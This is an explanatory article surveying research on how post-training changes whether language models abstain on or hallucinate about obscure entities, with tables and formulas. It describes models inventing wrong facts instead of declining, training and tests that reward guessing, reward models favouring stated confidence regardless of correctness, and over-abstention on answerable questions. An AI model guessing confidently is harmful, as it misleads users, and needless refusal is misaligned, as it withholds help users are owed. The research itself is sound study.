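# How post-training changes whether language models decline questions about obscure entities

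## What does it mean for a model to abstain on an obscure entity, and how is it measured?

When asked about a little-known person, place or work, a language model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or say that it does not know. Researchers call this last response abstention. How often each outcome occurs depends on what the model learned about the subject from its training text, and on how later training taught it to respond when it knows too little to answer.

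In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. The question has one right answer, and a chatbot that lacked it could have abstained by saying it didn't know. Instead, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007; the correct year is 2001). The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

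An obscure entity, or tail entity, is a real person, place, work or thing that appears rarely in a model's training text. "Tail" refers to the distribution of names in that text, where a few famous names take up much of the space and a very long list of others share the rest. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without a search engine or supplied documents. None of the chatbots in the dissertation test searched the web, so they relied on parametric knowledge alone.

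### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues passages fluently and already holds most of the facts that the finished model will be able to recall, but it has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they adjust the model's weights to make the responses they want to example prompts more likely. Preference tuning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO)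 uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and a checker scores each final answer as right or wrong.

Post-training adds few facts compared with pretraining, but it can greatly change how readily a model answers. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in what models write, which are falsehoods that the training text repeats often. That success is weak evidence about how post-training affects errors on facts the text mentions once or never, such as a person's birthday.

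### How researchers measure obscurity

*TailNLG* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that the field has no widely accepted definition of an obscure entity. It sorts entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *RPDR* (2026) treats a question as long-tail when the frequency of its subject falls below a chosen threshold, but this definition does not specify the threshold or how to count frequency.

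Page views are the easiest count of an entity's popularity to collect. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions widely used in later work on obscure facts. The paper sampled facts of 16 types (such as a work's author or director, or a person's occupation) from Wikidata, turned each into a question with a template, and recorded the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. It used page views instead of counting mentions in text because linking names across billions of words takes a lot of computing, and because the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training text. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the open model GPT-Neo 20B scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%; greater size helped mainly with popular subjects. These scores come from 2022 models and are long out of date.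 PopQA's original scoring is also limited for studying abstention because it counted only correct answers, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both scored zero.

A more direct method is to count documents in the training corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the corpora behind several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. The count is rough. In a check of 300 question–document pairs, a third of the documents held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant.

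Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is evidence against the idea that document count correlates with model accuracy only because questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It had little room to fall on questions that had few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

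One of their side results shows a limit of using page views to measure obscurity. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. Page views measure how obscure an entity is, but not how obscure a particular fact about it is. For example, a scientist may have a popular Wikipedia page even though almost no text records their birthday.

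Studies still use both page views and corpus counts to measure how obscure an entity is. *It's All Training* (2026) matched 600 test entities to 500 entities from a model's training material by daily Wikipedia views. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) called a concept rare if it had at most 15 exact matches in Dolma, a corpus of more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and common if it had at least 500. "Tail" results from different studies may therefore not concern the same kind of entity.

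### Why a base model errs on rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derived a lower limit on the errors that rarity causes. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, and birthdays are the standard example. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that did not see the date in training can only guess one of 365.

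The theorem uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often such unseen facts will come up. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear there only once, then roughly one future sighting in five will be of a new species. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how much the training text missed. A base model imitates that text, so it states birthdays where the text would, even for people whose birthdays were not in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

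The exact statement, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else among them, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays). The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements it rates as likely with the frequency of those statements in the real text. When N is 100 million, the two middle terms remove about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the round figure of 20% becomes about 18% for a model with δ of zero. The limit is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated algorithm can have an error rate barely above s.

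The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or a fact has many wordings. The bound explains only one source of error, however. It makes no prediction about national capitals, which appear many times in the text and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain why chatbots invent book and article references, a well-known fault, because most publications appear in the text more than once. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store lists of publications poorly.

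Post-training can break the theorem's calibration condition. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, so δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, whenever there is a gap, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the pretraining loss. Post-training optimizes for other objectives, so the theorem doesn't require a finished assistant to keep guessing birthdays. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to tests that reward it.

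### What counts as abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), has the broadest definition. It counts any refusal to answer as abstention and sorts the reasons by whether they come from the question itself, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is beyond any model's knowledge because the novel does not exist. For safety reasons, a model should refuse to write a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. With obscure entities, only the limits of the model's knowledge are at issue. A model that refuses to explain lock-picking may well be able to explain it, so a safety refusal is not evidence of a gap in its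 knowledge.

The behaviours may still share internal mechanisms. In the small model Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues computed a direction of internal activity associated with each reason for abstaining. Steering the model along one of these directions also changed how often it abstained for the other reasons. This suggests that safety training could also affect how often models decline questions about obscure people, though the researchers steered an already trained model and did not test training.

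Deciding whether a response is an abstention takes judgment. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a model says it cannot answer but guesses anyway. Most recent studies use another language model to label each response as an abstention or an attempt. Even a correctly labeled abstention can mislead. When Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand, they found false or invented information about related matters in 17% of them.

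Real obscure entities also differ from invented ones, which are plausible names that refer to nothing. Researchers use invented entities to test whether a model will describe something that does not exist. Abstaining is always right for an invented entity, but for a real one it is right only if the model lacks the answer. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented and rare concepts were correlated across models and types of question (a correlation of 0.755), and proposed using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models abstained more often on wholly fabricated artworks and papers than on real artworks from local galleries or real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The paper suggests that a real but obscure item may leave some trace in the training text, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to supply a correct one. The two findings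 are compatible, since the rates can move together while one stays well above the other.

### Coverage, risk and the abstention metrics

Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts, and risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. When a model gives each answer a confidence score, researchers can make it decline every question whose answer scores below a threshold, then vary the threshold and plot risk against coverage. If the model's confidence tracks its knowledge, risk falls as it attempts fewer questions.

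Abstention recall is the percentage of questions the model should decline that it does decline. Abstention precision is the percentage of its abstentions that were warranted. The over-abstention rate is the percentage of questions it could have answered correctly that it declines.

Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 300 questions on a 1,000-question test about obscure entities. Model A attempts every question and gets 300 right and 700 wrong. Model B declines 600 questions, including 60 it could have answered correctly, and gets 240 right and 160 wrong.

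| Measure | Calculation for B | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 30% | 24% |
| Coverage | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| Risk (wrong ÷ attempted) | 160 ÷ 400 | 70% | 40% |
| Over-abstention | 60 ÷ 300 | 0% | 20% |
| Abstention recall | 540 ÷ 700 | 0% | 77% |
| Abstention precision | 540 ÷ 600 | undefined | 90% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 160 ÷ 1,000 | 70% | 16% |
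| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 160 ÷ 760 | 100% | 21% |

Model B gave up six points of accuracy and avoided 540 wrong answers. By accuracy alone it is the worse model.

Calculating over-abstention requires knowing which 300 answers the model had. Real experiments have to estimate this, for instance by making the model answer every question and counting the correct answers. Lucky guesses inflate that count. In PopQA, models often did well on questions about an obscure subject's country, probably because a name can reveal the country. The label "answerable" can also distort the figure. Every question about a real entity has an answer somewhere, so an evaluator might mark all 1,000 as answerable, which would put Model B's over-abstention at 60% with no change in its behaviour.

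Published hallucination rates also need care, because papers use different denominators. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. Others divide by attempted questions, which gives what the table calls risk, or by the questions the model did not answer correctly. Jung and Gonen count any response to an invented concept as a hallucination unless it is an abstention. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. A model that attempted 100 of the 1,000 questions and got 50 wrong would have a lower rate than Model B over all questions (5% against 16%) but a higher one over attempted questions (50% against 40%).

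The gap between two models' hallucination rates can change a lot depending on which questions are counted. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the description of the entity 38.80% of the time, but Llama abstained far more. Over all questions, Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Over attempted questions only, the rates were about 44% and 60%, and over questions without a matching response, they were about 49% and 96%.

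The benchmark paper also warns of over-abstention, citing GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined between 49% and 56% of the questions. These rates do not show how many of the declined questions the models could have answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they should decline, reports abstention precision close to 1 on most of its datasets, which suggests little over-abstention. But precision rises with the share of questions in a test that should be declined, so a high value there is weak evidence about a set like PopQA, where every question has an answer.

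## Why can instruction tuning teach a model to answer about entities it barely knows?

Pretraining leaves a model guessing at facts it saw once or never, and instruction tuning is the developer's first chance to teach it to decline questions about them. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that the usual way of writing the training examples can teach it to guess instead. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman treats a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off that graph. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", the model already holds the fact and learns only to state what it knows. If an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model never picked up the answer, *Solo*, it learns to supply a title without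 knowing one, even though the example is true.

The same mismatch can also teach a model to withhold facts it has, if an example replies "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered.

The person writing the examples can check whether an answer is true, but not whether a particular model already knows it. A correct answer that is harmless for training a large base model may therefore harm a small one. Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes the examples. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often, because it learns to answer as ChatGPT does without having the same knowledge.

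### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

To find out what Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked it each of their questions 170 times, more than 15 million queries in all. They based the questions on Wikidata facts and asked each one with ten different prompts, collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

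| Category | Rule | Example | Share of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer is right under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer is right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
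| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 34% |

The Unknown share varied with the kind of fact, at 53% for questions about where a person was born and 5% for questions about which country a place is in.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share from the Unknown category. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), long enough for the model to reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about other people and places.

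The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples were close to neutral, since removing them barely changed test accuracy. As the model went on to memorise them, accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation:

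accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The line explains 86% of the variation. On this estimate, replacing learned known facts with learned unknown facts in a tenth of the training set lowers the score by about 1.6 points.

The model was losing facts it had held before. A version trained only on Unknown questions still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its early peak, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of fact that the training set left out, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds it included.

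Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's account, in which the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not back. Their main experiment tests that account only indirectly. The models answered every question, so the results show how often fine-tuning spoiled an answer the model used to get right, but not whether the model declines questions it could never answer, which Schulman's claim also covers. A side experiment, in which half the training questions were Unknown, comes closer to testing this. When the researchers replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know", the model attempted 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of its attempts right. With the true answers left in place, it attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

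### Answers to unfamiliar questions follow the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does with questions beyond its knowledge. They start from the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. When a base model has some trace of an answer, fine-tuning can link the question to it. When it has none, the model can still reduce the loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

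P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the target for example i and L is the loss. P is the same for every question. In supervised training, P is the mix of target answers among the unfamiliar examples, so the blind guess is a plausible birthday if those targets are all birthdays and an abstention if they all read "I don't know".

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice exam questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D, and in another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's answers moved closer to the mix of letters it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training.

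They ran a similar test with short trivia questions, counting a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. When every training question was paired with its true answer, the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were paired with "I don't know", the model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen training questions. That model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so it declined some questions it could answer and still guessed at some it couldn't. This control supports both halves of Schulman's argument, because the two training sets had the same number of "I don't know" answers and differed only in whether those answers matched what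 the model knew.

The experiment used one small model and fine-tuned it on a single task at a time. Kang and colleagues add that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

### Is the damage a habit of guessing or a loss of memory?

Newer models lose known facts in the same way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recreated the 2024 experiment with Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set reached 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

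The team then tested whether a habit of guessing explains the loss. They taught the model invented facts that assign places to countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both conditions. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. If the harm came from practice at giving ungrounded answers, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

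Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking subjects. Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that pairs a representation of each subject with its answer:

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

The function g decreases as its argument increases. The margin m is how far the stored answer's score exceeded the next-highest score before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and d is the dimension of the representations. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the stored subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, while learning the same fact about a random identifier barely changes it.

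This weakens the 2024 results as evidence for Schulman's mechanism but does not refute the mechanism. A model might learn to guess about strings that look like random identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues measured lost answers to well-known questions, not whether the model declined questions about unfamiliar places. Interference and a habit of guessing could both occur, each on a different kind of question.

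Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the overall share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data can be a misleading guide to the damage they do. They wrote synthetic biographies with four attributes per person (birth year, death year, major and university) and taught some of them to Qwen2.5-1.5B through extra pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which all the facts for one attribute were unknown and all the facts for the other three were known. Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by more than half, with smaller losses on the other types and on real Wikidata questions. Even a small number of unknown examples did severe damage when the data included no known examples of the same attribute, but performance declined slowly at first when known examples were mixed in.

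Those runs lasted three epochs by default, which Dang and colleagues describe as typical. In the 2024 study, the harm appeared only after five to ten epochs, so stopping early is a less reliable safeguard than that study suggested. Dang and colleagues also ran key experiments on three other models, up to Qwen2.5-32B, but most of their analysis concerns the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Ordinary instruction data is messier than any of these sets. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and responses of the kind Schulman had warned about. The model's final factual accuracy was 7.4 points below the best level any run reached, but only 2.6 points below the base model's. The effect on real data is therefore in the same direction as in the controlled tests, but much smaller.

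### Abstention on real instruction data

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the argument as it applies to abstention. It took 3,468 English prompts with crowd-written responses from the Open Assistant dataset and used GPT-5-mini to split each response into separate claims. For every claim that required knowledge, GPT-5-mini wrote five probing questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew an answer that agreed with it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it. By this test the model knew 79.4% of the claims, so about a fifth of what the responses would train it to state was outside its reliable knowledge.

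GPT-5-mini then rewrote the responses without the unknown claims, and replaced a response with an abstention when too little remained. Becker and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Qwen abstained on 4 people after training on the original responses and on 252 after training on the rewritten ones. For OLMo 3 7B, the counts were 3 and 120.

Those comparisons change several things at once, including the number of abstentions in the training data. In a more controlled experiment on Qwen, Becker and colleagues kept the numbers of prompts, ordinary responses (1,777) and abstentions (302) constant, and varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims they retained. They also tested the models on 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page.

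| Known share of factual claims in training | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Abstentions on 500 WildHalu entities | Supported claims in biographies | Share of biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, about 15% of their examples, yet the model trained with half its factual claims unknown almost never abstained on biographies. This is likely because its training data had "I don't know" for some questions beyond its knowledge and confident answers for many others, so abstentions no longer marked the limit of what it knew. Kang and colleagues' model with randomly placed abstentions was trained on a similar mix. Most of the change on biographies came as the share of known claims fell from 100% to 50%, so a moderate amount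 of unknown material may be enough to suppress abstention. But the experiment tested no settings between these two, and it covers one base model and one dataset. The number of claims per response also fell, from 16.5 in the all-known version to 12.6 in the all-unknown one.

Removing doubtful claims from training data does not by itself teach a model to abstain. Becker and colleagues also tried an earlier method that deletes claims to which the base model gives low probability. It raised the supported share of biography claims from 36.0% to 45.1%, but the model abstained on only 3 people. Deleting unfamiliar claims improves the model's answers but gives it no examples of what to do when it knows nothing. Another method replaced the crowd-written responses with the base model's own, on the theory that these would stay within its knowledge. This brought no improvement, and Becker and colleagues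 point out that a base model's own answers also contain invented claims.

### What the argument predicts for obscure entities

If mismatched examples teach guessing, a model should attempt more questions about obscure people and places as the share of unknown claims in its instruction data rises. The biography results fit this prediction, but they do not show how the effect varies with obscurity, because Becker and colleagues did not group their test entities by page views or mentions in the training text. Everyone in the biography test has a Wikipedia page, so the test leaves out the most obscure people.

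The popularity of the entities in the training examples should also matter. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts tended to be more accurate than models fine-tuned on less popular ones. Meta acted on this idea with Llama 3, according to Gekhman and colleagues, by aligning the instruction examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

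Filtering the training data down to facts a model knows well could make it less accurate on facts it only half knows, which include many facts about obscure entities. Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 60.1% accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions. Training on MaybeKnown facts raised this to 69.9%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely fell.

Under the interference account, facts with a small margin m should be lost first, which would put barely known entities at the greatest risk. The 2024 figures do not clearly support this. In the version trained only on Unknown questions, MaybeKnown accuracy fell from 52.9% to 36.6% between the early peak and the end of training, a smaller proportional loss than for HighlyKnown facts, and WeaklyKnown accuracy rose from 6.5% to 12.2%.

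The largest gap in this evidence is how scale affects abstention. A larger model knows more, so the same instruction data should contain fewer claims that are new to it, and its guessing should shift to more obscure entities. But Becker and colleagues tested abstention only up to 7 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues' test at 32 billion measured accuracy, not abstention. A larger instruction set did not remove the problem for Qwen 3 4B, which abstained on just 1 of the 500 biographies after supervised training on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture. Alibaba's finished version of the model abstained on 243, but it had different instruction data and further post-training, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

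## Does preference tuning make models answer more and abstain less?

In preference tuning, which usually follows instruction tuning, people choose between responses instead of writing them. They therefore don't have to write out facts the model may not know, which is one cause of the mismatch in instruction data. But people comparing two replies about an obscure entity often can't tell which is right, and may choose the one that sounds more helpful.

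The evidence is mixed. Models tend to state more confidence in their answers after preference tuning. But in the most detailed comparison of training stages, preference tuning also made models decline more of the questions they should decline. Neither result comes from tests on obscure entities.

### How human comparisons can reward a guess

Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about when a minor nineteenth-century painter was born. One gives a full date, and in the other the model says it doesn't know. The rater can't check the date, so the choice depends on how the replies read, and the date looks more like the help the user asked for. If 70 out of 100 raters would choose the date when it is correct, the same 70 would choose it when it is wrong.

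The reward model then learns to predict these choices by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

Here R is the score the reward model gives a response, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when the difference equals the log of the raters' odds, so if raters choose the date 70 times out of 100, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same would be true of any other plausible date.

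Next, the language model trains toward higher scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. At the ideal balance between the two,

odds of a date over an abstention = starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

With β at 0.5, the odds of answering rather than abstaining rise by a factor of 5.4, so a model that used to abstain on half of such questions would now abstain on about 16% of them. DPO is designed to reach the same balance.

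Raters can prevent this if they check enough answers. Assume that a rater who checks always prefers a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. Then

share of raters choosing the answer = cq + (1 − c)p

where c is the chance that the rater checks, q is the chance that the answer is right, and p is the chance that an unchecked answer beats an abstention. If p is 0.7 and the model's dates are right 10% of the time, abstention wins only once raters check more than a third of the answers. Many raters can check a capital city from memory, but a minor painter's birthday takes a search that may turn up nothing.

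Raters who distrust claims they can't check would have the opposite effect. If only 40 in 100 chose the unchecked date over an abstention, training would push the model toward abstaining, even on obscure questions it could answer. Preference tuning can therefore increase or reduce abstention, depending on the raters and their instructions.

A reward model may also favour confident answers to questions where no rater preferred them. On everyday questions, the better response is often the more confident one, so scoring confident wording highly is an easy way to predict raters' choices. The reward model could then score confident answers about obscure facts highly too.

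### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake. They used RewardBench, which pairs a better response to each prompt with a worse one, and added a line to the responses stating confidence from 0 to 10. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

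The researchers compared copies of the same response with high and low confidence numbers. The reward models scored the high-confidence copy higher both for the better response, where confidence is reasonable, and for the worse one. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the reward models picked the worse response far more often than they did without any numbers.

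Both reward models in this test showed the bias, including a DPO-tuned model that the researchers used as its own reward model. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely include stated confidence scores. The reward models therefore probably carried the bias over from the way winning responses usually sound. But the key comparisons changed only the confidence score attached to the same response, so they don't show how a reward model would score a wrong birthday against "I don't know".

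The researchers also used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, to compare two language models before and after preference tuning. A Llama 3 8B model underwent RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Tülu 2 7B underwent DPO. Before preference tuning, the instruction-tuned models spread their stated confidence across the scale. Afterward, they gave mostly high scores.

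This extended an older finding about a model's internal probabilities to the confidence it states in words. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that RLHF-trained models are overconfident, possibly because training concentrates probability on fewer outputs. Both predate today's models by several generations.

To see how the bias affects training, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on 20,480 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model's input included that number. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, answering without written reasoning.

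| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requested | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO with a recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

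Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their figures only weakly support this. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). For Mistral 7B it mostly rose, by small amounts. A model can become both more confident and better calibrated if its accuracy rises enough. On school maths problems with written reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to nearly 1 both before and after PPO, as they would if the model claimed almost full confidence in every answer.

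The clearest harm came when the reward model had access to the stated confidence. AUC on CommonsenseQA then fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so the model's confidence barely predicted whether its answers were right.

The last two rows of the table show the researchers' remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

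adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

r is the score for the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 0.4 below average loses another 0.4 if its stated confidence is 1 and gains 0.4 if it is 0.

Both remedies reduced calibration error, but on this dataset neither raised AUC above its level after instruction tuning alone. They brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy but didn't help it separate right answers from wrong ones, which it would need to do to decide when to abstain. They also depend on the reward model scoring good answers above bad ones. If neither the raters nor the reward model can tell whether a painter's birth date is correct, the adjustment can't penalise a confident wrong date.

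### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* provides the main evidence that preference tuning can increase abstention. Researchers at Meta assembled it from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly, and tested 20 models. They sorted the questions into six groups:

- no agreed answer exists, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics;
- the question rests on a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*;
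- the answer may have changed since pretraining;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- a passage or problem lacks a necessary detail ("underspecified context");
- the user's meaning is unclear.

A Llama 3.1 8B model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure was abstention recall.

Even the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, averaged a recall of 71%. Recall varied widely between datasets, from near-perfect on a set of unknowable questions to near zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger models did no better. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the scores don't measure current systems.

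To separate the effects of the post-training stages, the researchers used Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 base models. The institute released a checkpoint from each stage, so successive checkpoints differ by one kind of training. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B abstention recall | 70B accuracy | 70B abstention recall |
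|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After instruction tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

DPO raised abstention recall by 10 points at both model sizes, the opposite of what the argument about raters predicts. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose by 9 points, so the models abstained more without losing right answers on average. However, precision fell on questions about recent events as the models began to decline some they should have answered.

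Instruction tuning had less consistent effects. The 8B model declined more questions in most of the six groups, but its recall fell sharply on underspecified contexts. Because that group makes up 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, the 8B model's average recall barely changed. The Meta researchers suggest that the instruction data contained few questions of this kind. RLVR then lowered recall by two points at 8B and one at 70B. The researchers suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers teaches models to answer regardless, but such a small change is weak evidence on its own.

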